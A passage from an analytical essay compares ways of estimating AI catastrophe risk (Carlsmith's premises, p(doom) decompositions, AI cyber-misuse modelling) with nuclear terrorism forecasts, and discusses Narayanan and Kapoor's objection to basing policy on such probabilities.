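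Models of AI misuse handle dependence more practically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cyberattacks, such as ransomware, into a series of tactics. The probability of success at each tactic is conditional on success at the previous one, which implies success at all the earlier ones. The probabilities also depend on an AI system's score on standard tests of hacking ability. If skill helps at several steps, holding the score fixed accounts for part of the correlation between them. The model then compares the expected yearly losses when attackers use the best current AI with the losses if they had AI that got top marks on the tests.

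Modeling ransomware is a much easier problem than Carlsmith's. Ransomware attacks happen all the time, so analysts can compare predicted losses with real ones, and they can retest the AI system whenever it improves. But they can learn little from a good ransomware model about whether humanity could lose control permanently.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components and lists illustrative values for them beside overall estimates from public figures. It calls the task of choosing the values "daunting" and makes no prediction. Many sets of four values have the same product, so an overall estimate can't show which set is right.

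The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using such totals. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept forecasting as an academic activity and as something that may help companies. But they hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would harm the people and firms that benefit from them because of a speculative danger.

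The reviews of Carlsmith support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the numbers, because thoughtful people read the same text, answered the same questions, and gave estimates that differed by a factor of millions. It is less clear that this disagreement rules out any policy. A government could require safety tests because it thinks even a 1 percent risk would justify their cost, without deciding whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case against expensive restrictions that make sense only if one of the high estimates is correct.

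### How far does the nuclear parallel go?

Neither nuclear terrorism nor AI catastrophe has ever happened, and in both, analysts know most about the early steps and disagree greatly about the late ones. Bunn and Mueller differ most over what happens after terrorists have the nuclear material, while Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most over what happens after people build dangerous AI.

Everyone agrees that a terrorist bomb requires a series of successes, but people dispute how hard those successes are. With AI, people also dispute whether catastrophe or survival requires such a series.

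Unlike Carlsmith, Bunn counts repeated attempts. He treats a decade as several separate plots, each with its own chance of success, while Carlsmith's model follows one story about the world up to 2070. Counting each AI system that companies release as a separate attempt could be misleading, because many systems share training methods and are often copies of the same model, so they are likely to share faults. If 100 systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 percent. If there were instead a 1 percent chance that all 100 had the same fatal flaw, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 percent. As with backup pumps in a reactor, a shared fault would also make it harder to use one system as protection against another.

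A failed bomb plot also leaves the next group with much the same work, because it must find its own material and build its own device. But once somebody has discovered how to build powerful AI, others can copy the method, so Carlsmith's first premise stays true after a failure. Each year without nuclear terrorism counts slightly against Bunn's estimate. Years of safe experience with weaker AI systems are less informative about stronger ones, which may be able to do things that no earlier system could.
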